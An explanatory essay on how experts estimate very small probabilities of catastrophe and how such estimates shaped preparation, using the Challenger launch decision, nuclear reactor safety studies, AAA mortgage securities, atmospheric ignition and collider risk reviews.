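# How experts' low probability estimates affect preparation for rare catastrophes

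## What a low probability estimate is, and the example of the Challenger

A low probability estimate is an expert's statement, as a number or a phrase, that an event is very unlikely within a stated period, such as one flight, one year or one century. Governments and companies ask for these estimates when deciding how much to spend on guarding against a rare disaster. Preparation is anything people do before an event to prevent it or limit its harm, such as building barriers, holding reserves, making plans, monitoring or buying insurance. It takes money or time before anything has gone wrong, so an expert's estimate of "very unlikely" can determine whether anyone prepares.

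It is often right not to prepare for an event that experts consider very unlikely, since nobody can guard against everything. But a very small estimate looks the same whether it came from a long record of trials or from a feeling that the thing ought to be safe. The loss of the space shuttle Challenger is a useful first example because two groups at NASA, the American space agency, held estimates for the same event that differed by a factor of a thousand. Other shuttles kept flying until 2011, so both estimates can be checked against what happened.

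The space shuttle Challenger broke up 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, and all seven people aboard died. An O-ring, a rubber seal in a joint of the right-hand solid-fuel booster rocket, had failed and let out a flame that reached the main fuel tank. President Reagan appointed a commission under William Rogers to investigate. One member, a physicist, asked people across the programme how likely such a loss had been.

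### Where the two estimates came from

A probability is a number between 0, for what cannot happen, and 1, for what is certain. A small probability is easiest to understand as the number of trials in which the event would be expected once. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, his appendix to the commission's report, Richard Feynman found that estimates of the chance of losing the vehicle and its crew ranged from roughly 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000 per flight. Working engineers gave the higher figures and management the very low ones. At 1 in 100,000, Feynman observed, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one. At 1 in 100, it could expect to lose one about every three months.

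In the appendix, Feynman supports the engineers' estimate of 1 in 100 with the record of earlier rockets rather than a single calculation. Louis Ullian, the range safety officer, had reviewed nearly 2,900 earlier rocket flights and counted 121 failures, about 1 in 25. His count included the first flights of new designs, when engineers were still finding their mistakes, so Feynman thought 1 in 50 was fairer for a mature rocket. Special care with parts and inspection might bring the rate below 1 in 100, but he doubted that anyone could reach 1 in 1,000 with the technology of the day. A shuttle also carried two boosters, which doubled the failure rate for each flight.

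The main engines worked perfectly on the day of the accident, but their history was also worrying. They had run for about 250,000 seconds in total and failed seriously perhaps 16 times, 13 of them in the first half of that time. Feynman guessed that there would be at least one more surprise in the next 250,000 seconds. Each engine ran for about 500 seconds per mission, so the chance of a surprise was 1 in 500 per engine per mission, before adding the faults that engineers knew about and had not yet fixed. NASA's engineers at the Marshall centre estimated the total chance of failure at 1 in 300, an independent consultant at 1 or 2 in 100, and the Marshall engineers' managers at 1 in 100,000. Engineers at Rocketdyne, which made the engines, also gave a low estimate, 1 in 10,000.

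Management's figure had much less evidence behind it. In a safety analysis of February 1985, NASA officials set aside the record of unmanned rockets, arguing that the shuttle carried people and so "the probability of mission success is necessarily very close to 1.0." They preferred "engineering judgment" to numerical probabilities. Feynman could not tell whether they meant that success was nearly certain or that it ought to be. He also found it odd that they appealed to engineering judgment when the engineers themselves were much more pessimistic.

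Harry Jones, in *The Challenger tragedy was caused by an Apollo mistake, terminating risk analysis*, traces this attitude to the moon programme. A NASA analysis had put Apollo's chance of success below 5%. NASA's administrator at the time felt that "the numbers could do irreparable harm" and stopped the work. Apollo's success then seemed to show that careful design made such calculations unnecessary. IEEE Spectrum's *The Challenger Disaster* likewise reports that NASA preferred to achieve reliability through design, to the exclusion of quantitative risk analysis.

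The shuttle programme could not avoid numerical risk estimates entirely, because it was due to launch the Galileo probe, which carried plutonium. According to Jones, the first study for that launch found that solid-fuel boosters had failed about 1 time in 40, but NASA set that record aside and assumed a rate between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000. The Air Force objected that these figures had "no quantitative justification at all", and thought the boosters' record suggested a rate of around 1 in 100. NASA's Johnson Space Center then did its own analysis and put the probability of a booster failure at 1 in 100,000.

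That round number is somewhat suspect, because Feynman reports it from management for the loss of the whole vehicle and again for the engines, and Jones reports it for the boosters. The risk of the whole is roughly the sum of the risks of its parts, so these three figures can't all belong to one calculation. The number looks more like a target, and Huw Price's *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) describes it as the level of risk managers told the commission they were aiming for. Feynman left open whether the managers were reassuring the government to protect their funding or sincerely believed the figure. If they believed it, he thought, they could hardly have been talking to their own engineers.

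### The seals, and the night before the launch

The O-rings had been causing problems for years. *JSC Safety and Mission Assurance Space Shuttle Program Legacy Report* (Johnson, 2012) lists problems with the booster seals on 14 of the 24 shuttle flights before Challenger's final one, including all of the last ten.

Each of those flights returned safely, and officials took that as evidence of safety. Feynman thought the erosion was evidence of danger, because the designers had never meant the O-rings to erode. On one earlier flight, hot gas had eroded a ring to a depth of one third of its radius. In a test, engineers had needed to cut a full radius deep before a ring failed, so officials concluded that they had "a safety factor of three." Feynman replied that if an engineer builds a bridge to carry a certain load and a beam cracks a third of the way through under that load, the bridge has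 no safety factor, even though it is still standing. Officials also had a mathematical model of the erosion, but its main formula came from fitting a line to scattered data. Some of the points lay at twice the fitted value, so the scatter alone made it reasonable to expect erosion twice as deep as predicted.

The people most worried were at Thiokol, which supplied the booster seals. Price retells the story from interviews that the Thiokol engineer Roger Boisjoly and a colleague gave to National Public Radio a few weeks after the accident. Six months before the launch, Boisjoly had written to his managers predicting "a catastrophe of the highest order". The day before the launch, temperatures were forecast to fall below freezing, and he and four colleagues concluded that flying would be too dangerous. They argued for hours, and at first Thiokol's managers agreed with them and formally recommended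 a delay.

NASA officials on the conference call then challenged the recommendation. George Hardy said he was appalled by it. Lawrence Mulloy, a shuttle programme manager, asked, "When do you want me to launch – next April?" According to the engineers, Thiokol's managers "put their management hats on" under this pressure, overruled the engineers and told NASA to go ahead. This account may be biased because it comes from two men who lost the argument and were proved right, but Jones reports the same outcome.

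Jones also explains that the engineers needed proof because the formal launch process required quantitative data to cancel a launch, and engineers' concerns did not count as data. Thiokol's engineers had evidence that the seals were failing to work as designed, but they had no results from a launch in such cold because no shuttle had flown in it. They worried most that nobody knew how the seals would behave, but this lack of knowledge also meant they could not prove that the launch was unsafe, and NASA went ahead with it.

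Price objects that this misplaces the burden of proof. A criminal court puts the burden on the prosecution because convicting an innocent person is the worse mistake. In a launch decision, the worse mistake is to fly when one should have waited, so the people who want to fly should bear the burden, and the worse the possible accident, the less evidence it should take to stop them. Price concedes that a big enough imagined disaster would then be grounds for forbidding almost anything, and he says that any practical answer has to rely on the expertise of whoever raises the alarm. The Thiokol engineers were asking for a delay, and their expertise was easy to judge because they had designed the system whose failure they were predicting.

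The sociologist Diane Vaughan, whose research Jones summarises, expected to find misconduct but found that people had followed the procedures. Flight after flight, they had classed the O-ring problem as an acceptable risk through the standard safety process, until erosion seemed normal. "It was conformity, not deviance, that caused the disaster," she wrote. In Price's account, nobody on the call cited the figure of 1 in 100,000. If the figure mattered that night, it probably mattered indirectly, as part of a shared belief that the shuttle was safe unless someone could show otherwise.

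### The estimates against 135 flights

The shuttle flew 135 times. The second loss came in February 2003, when Columbia broke up on its way home after insulating foam had damaged the heat protection on its left wing. If every flight carries the same chance *p* of loss, independently of the others, the chance of two or more losses in 135 flights is

1 − (1 − *p*)^135 − 135 × *p* × (1 − *p*)^134.

The last two terms are the chances of no loss and of exactly one loss. The table uses the two estimates that Feynman contrasted and two earlier analyses, by Wiggins and by Weatherwax. *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks* (Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, 2014) reproduces the results of both analyses.

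| Chance of loss per flight | Average number of losses in 135 flights | Chance of two or more |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 (management) | 0.001 | about 1 in a million |
| 1 in 10,000 (Wiggins, lower figure) | 0.01 | about 1 in 11,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 (Wiggins, higher figure) | 0.14 | 0.8% |
| 1 in 100 (engineers) | 1.35 | 39% |
| 1 in 35 (Weatherwax) | 3.9 | 90% |

Two losses would be unsurprising if the engineers' estimate was right, but extremely unlikely if management's was. Two losses are too few to distinguish well between closer estimates, such as 1 in 100 and 1 in 35, which both fit the record reasonably well. The calculation also assumes that the risk was constant over thirty years, which it was not.

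NASA returned to that question near the end of the programme. *Shuttle Risk Progression* (Hamlin, 2011) re-estimated the risk of earlier flights using the agency's most mature probabilistic risk assessment and what had been learned since those flights. The assessment is a model that lists the ways a shuttle could be lost and adds up their probabilities. Hamlin found that the risk barely fell over the first 25 flights because nobody had dealt with its main sources. It fell in steps, mostly after the two accidents had made those sources obvious, and by the end of the programme it was lower by almost a factor of ten.

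The chance of losing vehicle and crew was 1 in 12 on the first flight and 1 in 90 by one of the last, according to figures from Hamlin's paper cited in *Space Shuttle Flight Software Potential Loss of Crew Errors* (Orr, 2015). *First shuttle flights had 1 in 9 chance of tragedy* (Pearlman, 2011) gives slightly different numbers, taken from a newspaper report of the study: 1 in 9 on each of the first nine flights and 1 in 10 on each of the next 16, the last of which was Challenger's final flight. By either set of figures, the engineers had been too optimistic by a factor of about ten, and management by a factor of about ten thousand.

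The retrospective figures may be a little high. If the newspaper's numbers were right, the chance of getting through the 24 flights before the accident without a loss was only about 7%. Those flights may simply have been lucky. People who build a model after two accidents will also give those accidents plenty of weight.

John Shannon, the shuttle programme manager in 2011, said of the true risk that "there was no way to know at the time". Benjamin and colleagues removed from the retrospective model what NASA had learned from the two accidents, and found that the actual risk just before Challenger's last flight was about five times what a detailed analysis would have given then. If the true risk was 1 in 10, such an analysis would have given about 1 in 50. This supports Shannon's claim as far as the full figure is concerned. The fivefold gap is an example of argument error, a flaw in the theory,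 model or calculation behind an estimate that the estimate doesn't account for. But NASA could have arrived at 1 in 50 in 1986, and Feynman took the same figure from Ullian's count of old rocket failures.

### From the estimate to the decision

How much the gap between the estimates matters depends on what is at stake. Expected loss is the probability of an event multiplied by the loss it would cause. IEEE Spectrum put the material loss at $3 billion for the vehicle. Leaving aside the seven lives, the expected loss per flight is $30,000 at management's estimate of 1 in 100,000 and $30 million at the engineers' estimate of 1 in 100. As a hypothetical example, suppose that a new booster joint had cost $100 million and removed the danger altogether. It would have paid for itself within four flights at the engineers' estimate, but would have taken more than 3,000 at management's. The action threshold,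 the probability above which preparing costs less than the loss it should avert, lies between the two estimates.

One accident cannot show whether an estimate was good, because unlikely things do happen. The usual test is calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. For example, about one in ten of the events to which a forecaster gives a 10% probability should occur. This test is nearly useless for very small probabilities. Feynman pointed out that if the true risk were 1 in 100,000, NASA would see only a string of perfect flights, from which it could not calculate a precise figure. He added that a much larger risk would show up earlier as troubles and near failures, and the shuttle's history included many of these.

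A low probability estimate becomes a confident dismissal when the expert makes no stated allowance for being wrong and others treat the estimate as a reason not to prepare. Management's estimate included no such allowance, and a planned redesign of the booster joint had low priority and was long delayed. It is harder to establish whether the estimate held back the redesign or was merely convenient for people with a schedule to keep.

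Before a result like this, someone calculates an estimate, someone explains it to others, an organisation makes a decision based on it, and someone weighs new warnings against it. Any of these steps can go wrong even when the others go well. Ullian's calculation was reasonable, but it didn't change how NASA described the shuttle. At the first launch in 1981, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Although Safer, Space Shuttle Is Still a Risky Ride*, the agency assured the public that the shuttle was as safe as a Boeing 747. Better wording would not have been enough either. Even if everyone on the call the night before the Challenger launch had agreed that the risk was 1 in 100, the launch could still have gone ahead, because stopping it required data.

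Even a correct average can misstate the risk on a particular day. The engineers' estimate of 1 in 100 was for shuttle flights in general, but Boisjoly and his colleagues were objecting to one flight, in colder weather than at any previous shuttle launch, with seals that had not worked properly on each of the last ten flights.

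## How experts arrive at very small probabilities, and where the calculation fails

NASA's engineers could base their estimate of 1 in 100 on the record of earlier rockets. Most rare disasters have left no record of that size, and experts usually estimate their probability in one of three ways. They count past events, multiply the failure rates of the safeguards that would all have to fail, or fit a curve to small events and extend it to large ones. Each method can give a figure like one in a million, but only if experts assume something that the data can rarely confirm.

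### Counting past events

Counting past events works well for estimating the probability of fairly common ones, but if an event has never happened, the count gives only an upper limit. After *n* trials without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, because even at that rate there is a 5% chance of seeing none. A thousand trials without a failure are therefore strong evidence against any rate above 1 in 333. Equally strong evidence against a rate above 1 in a million would require three million trials without a failure.

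Nuclear engineers had little operating experience to draw on when they began to estimate how often a reactor would melt its fuel. By 1975, American commercial reactors had run for about 200 reactor-years (one reactor-year is one reactor running for one year) without such an accident. That record is evidence against rates above about 1 in 67 per reactor-year, but it is too short to distinguish a rate of 1 in 1,000 from one of 1 in a million. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission acknowledged in its *Reactor Safety Study* (1975) that the risks "had to be estimated, rather than measured".

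Counting also assumes the trials are alike. Siu, Stutzke and colleagues (2016), in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment and Regulatory Decisionmaking*, a report for the NRC, object that worldwide accident statistics treat all reactors as interchangeable, regardless of design, site or improvements made since earlier accidents. People also disagree about what to count. After the Fukushima accident of 2011, Cochran counted 11 core accidents in 14,400 reactor-years, including one at an experimental reactor, and got a rate of 8 per 10,000 reactor-years. Kaiser counted three accidents and got 2 per 10,000.

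### Multiplying failure rates in a fault tree

A fault tree is a diagram that starts with an accident, such as a melted reactor core, and works back to the combinations of failures that could cause it. Pumps, valves and generators fail often enough for engineers to know their failure rates. Engineers can multiply these rates to calculate the probability of an accident that has never happened.

Suppose that a plant has two safeguards, that each fails 1 time in 1,000 when needed, and that an accident happens only if both fail. If the failures are independent, so that one makes the other no more likely, the probability of an accident is 1/1,000 × 1/1,000, or 1 in a million. Now suppose that 5% of each safeguard's failures have a common cause, a single event that disables both, such as a flood that reaches two generators in the same basement. The probability becomes

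0.05 × 1/1,000 + (0.95 × 1/1,000)² ≈ 0.00005 + 0.0000009 ≈ 1 in 20,000.

The accident is now about 50 times more likely, and 98% of the risk comes from the common cause. Adding safeguards doesn't help much. If a third safeguard also fails 1 time in 1,000, a calculation that assumes independence gives 1 in a billion, but the real figure stays at about 1 in 20,000 if the same flood reaches all three. The 5% is an invented figure. The true share is hard to measure in a real plant because the whole system has to fail before anyone sees the common cause.

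Nuclear analysts know this and include common causes in their models. Sornette, Maillart and Kröger (2012), in *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems*, argue that the standard method still treats them too narrowly. It represents common causes as single estimated fractions, analyses one reactor at a time, and mostly leaves out cascades, in which one failure makes the next more likely. It also treats the plant as largely isolated from its surroundings. At Fukushima, one earthquake and tsunami led to core damage in three neighbouring reactors.

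Fault trees have done better on individual safety systems. Siu and colleagues cite a comparison of predicted and recorded reliability for five types of reactor system. The predictions matched the records reasonably well for four types, and the fifth had too little operating data for a useful comparison. Fault trees therefore seem weakest at accounting for systems that fail together and for failures that nobody thought to put in the diagram.

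### Extending a curve beyond the data

For floods, financial losses and many other hazards, small events are common and large ones are rare. An analyst can fit a curve to the small events and extend it to estimate the probability of an event larger than any on record. The part of the curve that covers large events is called its tail.

The estimated probability of an extreme event is very sensitive to small errors. Suppose that a river's highest level each year follows the normal distribution, or bell curve. A level five standard deviations (the usual measure of spread) above the average should occur about once in 3.5 million years. If the true standard deviation is a quarter larger than the analyst thought, that level is only four standard deviations above the average and should occur about once in 32,000 years. A 25% error in the spread, which could easily arise from having only a few decades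 of records, changes the answer more than a hundredfold.

Choosing the wrong shape of curve can do even more damage. Sornette and colleagues looked at 99 accidents and incidents at nuclear facilities between 1952 and 2009, which Sovacool had collected from archives and press reports. The losses followed a power law,

Pr(loss ≥ *S*) = *C* / *S*^0.7,

where *S* is the size of the loss and *C* is a constant. Under this law, a loss ten times larger is only about five times rarer. The curve that reactor safety studies had calculated in the 1970s falls much faster. For losses above $1 billion, Sornette and colleagues found that it underestimated the frequency by a factor of about 100.

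This comparison is rough because the calculated curve was for 100 reactors, while Sovacool's list covers many kinds of nuclear facility and includes only a handful of very large events. Still, the shape persisted when Sornette and colleagues split the data by period. After the Chernobyl accident in 1986, the rate of incidents fell by about 70%, but they found no significant change in the proportion that became very costly. The industry seems to have got better at preventing incidents but not much better at containing them.

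### The chance that the argument is wrong

All three methods give the probability of a disaster on the condition that their assumptions hold. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, turn this into a formula. Let X mean that the disaster happens and A that the expert's argument is sound. P(X|A) is the probability of X given A. Then

P(X) = P(X|A) P(A) + P(X|not A) P(not A).

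An expert's report gives only P(X|A), the probability of a catastrophe X if the expert's argument A is sound, because no argument can fully account for the possibility that it is itself mistaken. The full probability is P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|¬A)P(¬A). Anyone who relies on the report has to estimate the last term, which covers the case where the argument is wrong.

In their example, a report puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion. The argument looks very solid, so they give it only a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed. They also think the catastrophe very unlikely even if the argument is flawed, and use 1 in 1,000 for that too. The result is

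P(X) = 0.000000001 × 0.999 + 0.001 × 0.001 ≈ 0.000001001,

or just over one in a million. This is a thousand times the report's figure, and almost all of it comes from the second term. If the report's authors redid their work and got one in a trillion, the total would hardly move.

Ord and colleagues defend the 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw by citing how often journals retract papers. The raw rate in a large medical database was about 6 in 100,000, but a statistical model estimated that it would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Many flawed papers are never retracted, so the rate of serious flaws should be higher still. However, these are medical papers, and Ord and colleagues concede that papers in the hard sciences may contain fewer errors.

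The other number, P(X|not A), is much harder to justify. If it is one in a million rather than 1 in 1,000, the total in the example is only about two in a billion, and the correction hardly matters. If it is 1 in 10, the total is 1 in 10,000. A bad argument for safety is not evidence of danger, so the number to use is roughly the probability one would have given the disaster before seeing the argument. People can reasonably disagree about that probability by a factor of a thousand or more, and the formula doesn't help them choose a value.

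#### Theory, model and calculation

To make the chance of a flaw easier to judge, Ord and colleagues divide an argument into three parts. When astronomers estimate whether an asteroid will hit the Earth, the theory is the law of gravity. The model is their choice of which bodies to include and what positions, speeds and masses to give them. The calculation is the arithmetic that follows. An argument is sound only if all three are good enough for the purpose, so

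P(A) = P(theory adequate) × P(model adequate, given the theory) × P(calculation correct).

Calculation errors are common even where lives depend on the answer. NASA lost the Mars Climate Orbiter in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones. Hospital staff get about 1–2% of drug doses wrong. Ord and colleagues assume that risk analysts are more careful than this, but not by many orders of magnitude, and suggest an error rate of 1 in 1,000 per simple calculation.

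Their example of a bad model is Castle Bravo, an American hydrogen bomb test in 1954. Its designers expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons but got 15, because they left out the reactions of lithium-7, an ingredient in the bomb's fuel. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one fisherman died. The example of a failed theory is Lord Kelvin's calculation, based on the Earth's heat, that the planet was 20 to 40 million years old. He couldn't account for the heat from radioactivity because nobody had discovered it yet.

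An expert can look for the first two kinds of error by checking the arithmetic and asking what the model leaves out. A gap like Kelvin's can't be detected from within the theory, so an estimate of P(theory adequate) can rest on little more than how often similar theories have failed.

#### Two objections

One objection is that a flawed argument might have overstated the danger, so doubt about the argument is no reason to raise the estimate. Ord and colleagues reply that almost any value of P(X|not A), the probability of the catastrophe if the argument is flawed, will be higher than one in a billion. The overall probability, P(X), is a weighted average of P(X|not A) and P(X|A), the probability if the argument is sound, so it must then go up.

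Experts sometimes overestimate risks. According to Siu and colleagues, early reactor studies relied on expert judgement for how often accident sequences would begin, and those estimates proved higher than the rates in the later operating record. But an estimate of one in a billion can be too high by at most one in a billion, and it can be too low by far more. The possibility of error should therefore raise the estimate, by an amount that depends on P(X|not A), the probability of the catastrophe if the argument behind the estimate is wrong.

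The other objection is that some doubt always remains, so no argument could ever show anything to be safe. Someone could forbid dropping a pencil on these grounds. Ord and colleagues answer that nobody knows of any way dropping a pencil could destroy the world, so not dropping it seems just as likely to do so, and the two expected losses cancel out. This answer is convincing for the pencil but less helpful once somebody has proposed a mechanism, however speculative, because the expected losses no longer balance. Ord and colleagues have no rule for how plausible a mechanism must be before it deserves attention.

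They also say that a second, independent argument reduces the remaining doubt, and that people can accept whatever doubt is left once it is small compared with the stakes. This is a better answer, but it works only if the two arguments fail independently. The same condition applied to the two safeguards in the fault tree.

Their own paper could also be wrong. They calculate that in the one-in-a-billion example, someone who gives the paper only a 10% chance of being right should still estimate the probability at about one in ten million, a hundred times the report's figure.

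### Reactor core damage since 1975

Nuclear power is a rare case where a small calculated probability can be compared with decades of experience. Before anyone had built a full fault tree for a reactor, the estimates came from asking experts. A 1957 poll put the probability of a very large accident at around one in a million per reactor-year, according to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*. The US Atomic Energy Commission admitted at the time that nobody would ever know the exact figure.

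The Reactor Safety Study replaced this poll with three years of work by about 60 people under Norman Rasmussen of MIT. Siu and colleagues give its result as about 5 core accidents per 1,000 years across a fleet of 100 reactors, or 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year. The study's charts allowed for errors of up to a factor of 5 in either direction.

Since then, reactors have suffered core damage at Three Mile Island in the United States (1979), Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine (1986) and Fukushima (2011). Sornette and colleagues count three to five events in 10,000 to 15,000 reactor-years, depending on whether the three Fukushima reactors count as one event or three.

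| Record | Reactor-years | Core damage expected at 1 in 20,000 | Observed | Chance of at least as many as observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World, Fukushima counted once | 15,000 | 0.75 | 3 | 4% |
| United States | 3,840 | 0.19 | 1 | 17% |

Judging by the world record, the estimate appears too low by a factor of about four, or nearly seven if each Fukushima reactor counts separately. But Rasmussen's team studied American water-cooled reactors, and Chernobyl's design was quite different. The American record alone is compatible with their figure. The world record is too if the factor of 5 in the charts also applies to core damage, because almost four events would be expected at a rate of 1 in 4,000.

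Statisticians have mostly been more critical. *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (2015), a statistical analysis of nuclear accidents, reports that such studies have "almost universally" found that safety analysis dramatically underestimates the risk. Sornette and colleagues calculate that the industry's figures would predict about 0.1 large releases of radioactivity over the whole history of nuclear power, whereas the researchers count two to four. With so few events, the result depends heavily on how a large release is defined. Siu and colleagues also require that the release come before an effective evacuation, and they count only Chernobyl.

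Even the less favorable figures put the 1975 estimate within a factor of ten of the record, whereas NASA's management was wrong about the shuttle by a factor of a thousand or more. Rasmussen's team had failure rates for real parts, which probably explains much of the difference. The team went wrong where its method is known to be weak. According to Siu and colleagues, the study gave no numerical estimate for core damage caused by earthquakes or by fires inside the plant, and an earthquake and the tsunami that followed caused the Fukushima accident. According to the NRC's own history, the team also presented its low probabilities with more confidence than the limited data justified.

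### Top-rated mortgage securities before 2008

Banks used much the same multiplication to turn risky home loans into securities that rating agencies gave their safest grade, AAA. A mortgage security pays investors from the repayments on many loans. The bank divides it into slices (tranches), and the lowest take the first losses. Investors in a higher tranche lose money only if losses from defaults wipe out all the tranches below it.

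*The Dark Magic of Structured Finance* (2010), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, gives a simplified example in which 100 mortgages, each with a 5% chance of default, are divided into 100 tranches. The tenth tranche fails only if ten or more mortgages default, which has a probability of 2.82%. Pooling 100 of these tenth tranches and dividing them in the same way produces a new tenth tranche with only a 0.05% chance of failing, about 1 in 1,800, even though each mortgage is still as likely to default as before.

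Angry Bear's *Find the Mistake* points out in reply that these figures are correct only if each mortgage defaults independently of the others. The Baseline Scenario's *Structured Finance for Beginners* (2009) explains why the defaults were not independent. Many of the loans came from similar housing developments in the same few states, especially California, Nevada and Florida, and falling house prices and a recession got borrowers everywhere into trouble at the same time.

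The second round of pooling also magnifies any error in the default rate. If the chance of default is 7.5% rather than 5%, the tenth tranche from the first round has a 22% chance of failing rather than 2.82%. The tenth tranche from the second round, whose estimated chance of failing was 1 in 1,800, then has more than a 99.9% chance of failing. The Baseline Scenario gives a less extreme example, in which the same rise in defaults takes a repackaged security from AAA to BBB−, the lowest investment grade.

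Losses after 2007 followed this pattern. AAA securities backed directly by home loans mostly held up. Those issued up to 2008 had lost 2.3% on average by the end of 2013, and the ones backed by subprime loans, which went to borrowers with poor credit, did particularly well. Collateralised debt obligations (CDOs), which banks made by pooling existing tranches, did far worse. Of 30 AAA tranches that Merrill Lynch underwrote in 2007, rating agencies soon cut 27 to junk. A downgrade is a revised forecast rather than a default, so these figures can't be compared directly with a predicted default rate. But a security with a 1 in 1,800 chance of failing should almost never become junk within a year or two.

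### Igniting the atmosphere

During the atomic bomb project of the Second World War, the physicist Edward Teller raised the possibility that the heat of the explosion would make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse, releasing enough energy to spread the reaction around the world. His colleagues had to rely on calculations from physical theory because they had no past events to count or failure rates to multiply.

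Popular accounts often attach a probability to this fear. The probability comes from a 1959 article by the novelist Pearl Buck, based on an interview with Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders. Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* says Compton decided to go ahead only if the calculated chance was below three in a million. Scientific American's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* gives the figure as slightly less than one in three million, which is nine times smaller. The Nautilus figure is a limit on the risk Compton would accept, and these accounts show no calculation behind either figure.

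Hans Bethe, who headed the project's theoretical division, was certain ignition could not happen. The physicist H.C. Dudley revived the fear in 1975. Discover's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes a reply to him, which said that ignition was "simply impossible" and that there had never been a probability of it.

Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller explained the physics in a 1946 paper, a year after the first test. A reaction can spread through the air only if fusion produces energy faster than the hot air loses it as radiation. They found that the losses always exceeded the gains, even when they deliberately exaggerated how readily nitrogen would react. They called it disquieting that the margin narrowed at very high temperatures, though reaching those temperatures would have required far bigger bombs than anyone was then planning.

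The three physicists concluded that it was unreasonable to expect the reaction to spread. But as the historian Alex Wellerstein points out on his Nuclear Secrecy Blog, they ended the paper by calling further work "highly desirable" because the argument was complex and good experimental data were lacking. Teller had been firmer in a letter of October 1945, in which he saw "not the remotest possibility" that a future hydrogen bomb would ignite the air. He thought the risk had been greater at the first test, when the conclusions required longer extrapolations from known facts. Wellerstein suspects that Teller emphasized the earlier doubt to make his new confidence more persuasive.

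The physicists were right. In 1979 Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood calculated that setting off such a reaction would take a bomb of 20 million megatons and oceans with twenty times as much deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, as they contain. This calculation is stronger evidence than the planet's survival because it shows how far real conditions are from dangerous ones. With a margin that large, an error like the one at Castle Bravo, where bomb designers were wrong by a factor of two or more, would not have mattered.

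### Disaster at particle colliders

Half a century later, physicists faced similar questions about the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) at Brookhaven in New York. The main fear was that strangelets, hypothetical particles of "strange matter", might turn any ordinary matter they touched into more strange matter, until the whole Earth was converted.

Brookhaven asked a group of physicists to review the danger. Jaffe, Busza and colleagues argued in *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC* that a dangerous strangelet would have to meet four separate requirements, including stability at large sizes and a negative charge. As further evidence, they noted that the Moon and the stars still exist after billions of years of high-energy cosmic ray collisions.

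Dar, De Rújula and Heinz put a number on the cosmic ray argument in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?* (1999). If cosmic ray collisions produced dangerous strangelets, some would drift through space, end up in newly forming stars and make those stars explode. Astronomers know roughly how often stars explode, which limits how often this could happen. From that limit, they calculated that the probability of disaster was below 2 in a billion per year of running the collider, and concluded that the experiment was safe "beyond reasonable doubt". They admitted that someone could always invent a special hypothesis to escape the argument.

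Ord and colleagues count around 30 steps in this reasoning. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the argument would have a 0.3% chance of being flawed, over a million times the probability it produced. *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC* (Kent, 2000) identified possible flaws in the limits taken from cosmic rays. It also noted that a revised version of the Brookhaven review accepted that all such limits could be invalid if strangelets had certain unlucky properties.

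Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a subtler gap in 2005, when the collider had been running for five years. Even if planets were often destroyed in this way, all observers would be living on planets that had survived, so the Earth's survival is weaker evidence than it seems. They corrected for this using the Earth's age. If such disasters were common, observers should expect to live on a planet that formed early, but the Earth formed rather late. Their corrected estimate was below one in a trillion per year, which was lower than the earlier estimate.

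The argument therefore had a real flaw, but the danger turned out to be no greater, and Kent's work suggests why. In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (2004), he objects to the way physicists had presented these limits as safe, but he also writes that the theoretical arguments against stable, negatively charged strangelets, and against a collider producing them, are generally regarded as convincing. The flaws he had found did not affect those arguments, so P(X|not A), the probability of catastrophe if the cosmic ray argument failed, would still have been low.

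Ord and colleagues were less willing to assume a low chance of disaster given a flawed safety argument for the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) at CERN, near Geneva, where the worry was about black holes. They supposed, for illustration, that society would accept 1,000 expected deaths from the experiment. With 6.5 billion people at risk, the probability of disaster from a flawed argument would have to stay below about 1.5 in 10 million. Even if the argument had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. They thought it overconfident to assume a figure that low without justification. Many physicists would have thought 0.15% absurdly high, but the safety report gave no figure for this chance.

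### Repairing the estimate

Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano protected the LHC report against a flawed argument in the most useful way, by making three arguments, each of which matters only if the earlier ones fail. First, several physical theories imply that tiny black holes evaporate almost at once. Second, if they don't evaporate, they should be unable to shed their electric charge. Cosmic rays would then already have left charged black holes inside the Earth and other bodies, with no visible harm. Third, if black holes are both stable and neutral, any kind that could consume the Earth quickly would also have destroyed white dwarfs and neutron stars that astronomers can still see.

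A second argument is well worth having even if it shares some flaws with the first. In the one-in-a-billion example, a single argument with a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed left a total probability of about one in a million. If a second, equally reliable argument is fully independent of the first, both are flawed only 1 time in a million, and the total falls to about two in a billion. If 5% of each argument's flaws are common to both, the total is about 1 in 20 million, which is much higher than with full independence but still 20 times lower than with one argument.

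Arguments can share flaws when they share a theory, a set of data or an author. Tegmark and Bostrom's estimate used parts of the Brookhaven analysis, so a mistake in those parts could have affected both. Giddings and Mangano's argument based on observations of stars does not assume that black holes evaporate, so it can still hold if the theory of evaporation is wrong.

Ord and colleagues also suggest easier fixes. Other people can repeat the calculation from the beginning, which should catch arithmetic errors but may miss a bad theory that everyone accepts. An organisation can have one team assess the risk and another argue that the danger is real, with each criticising the other's work. If a method also predicts smaller, more common accidents, analysts can compare those predictions with the record, as Sornette and colleagues did for nuclear losses. Before 2007, a bank could have asked what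 its AAA tranches would be worth if defaults rose by half.

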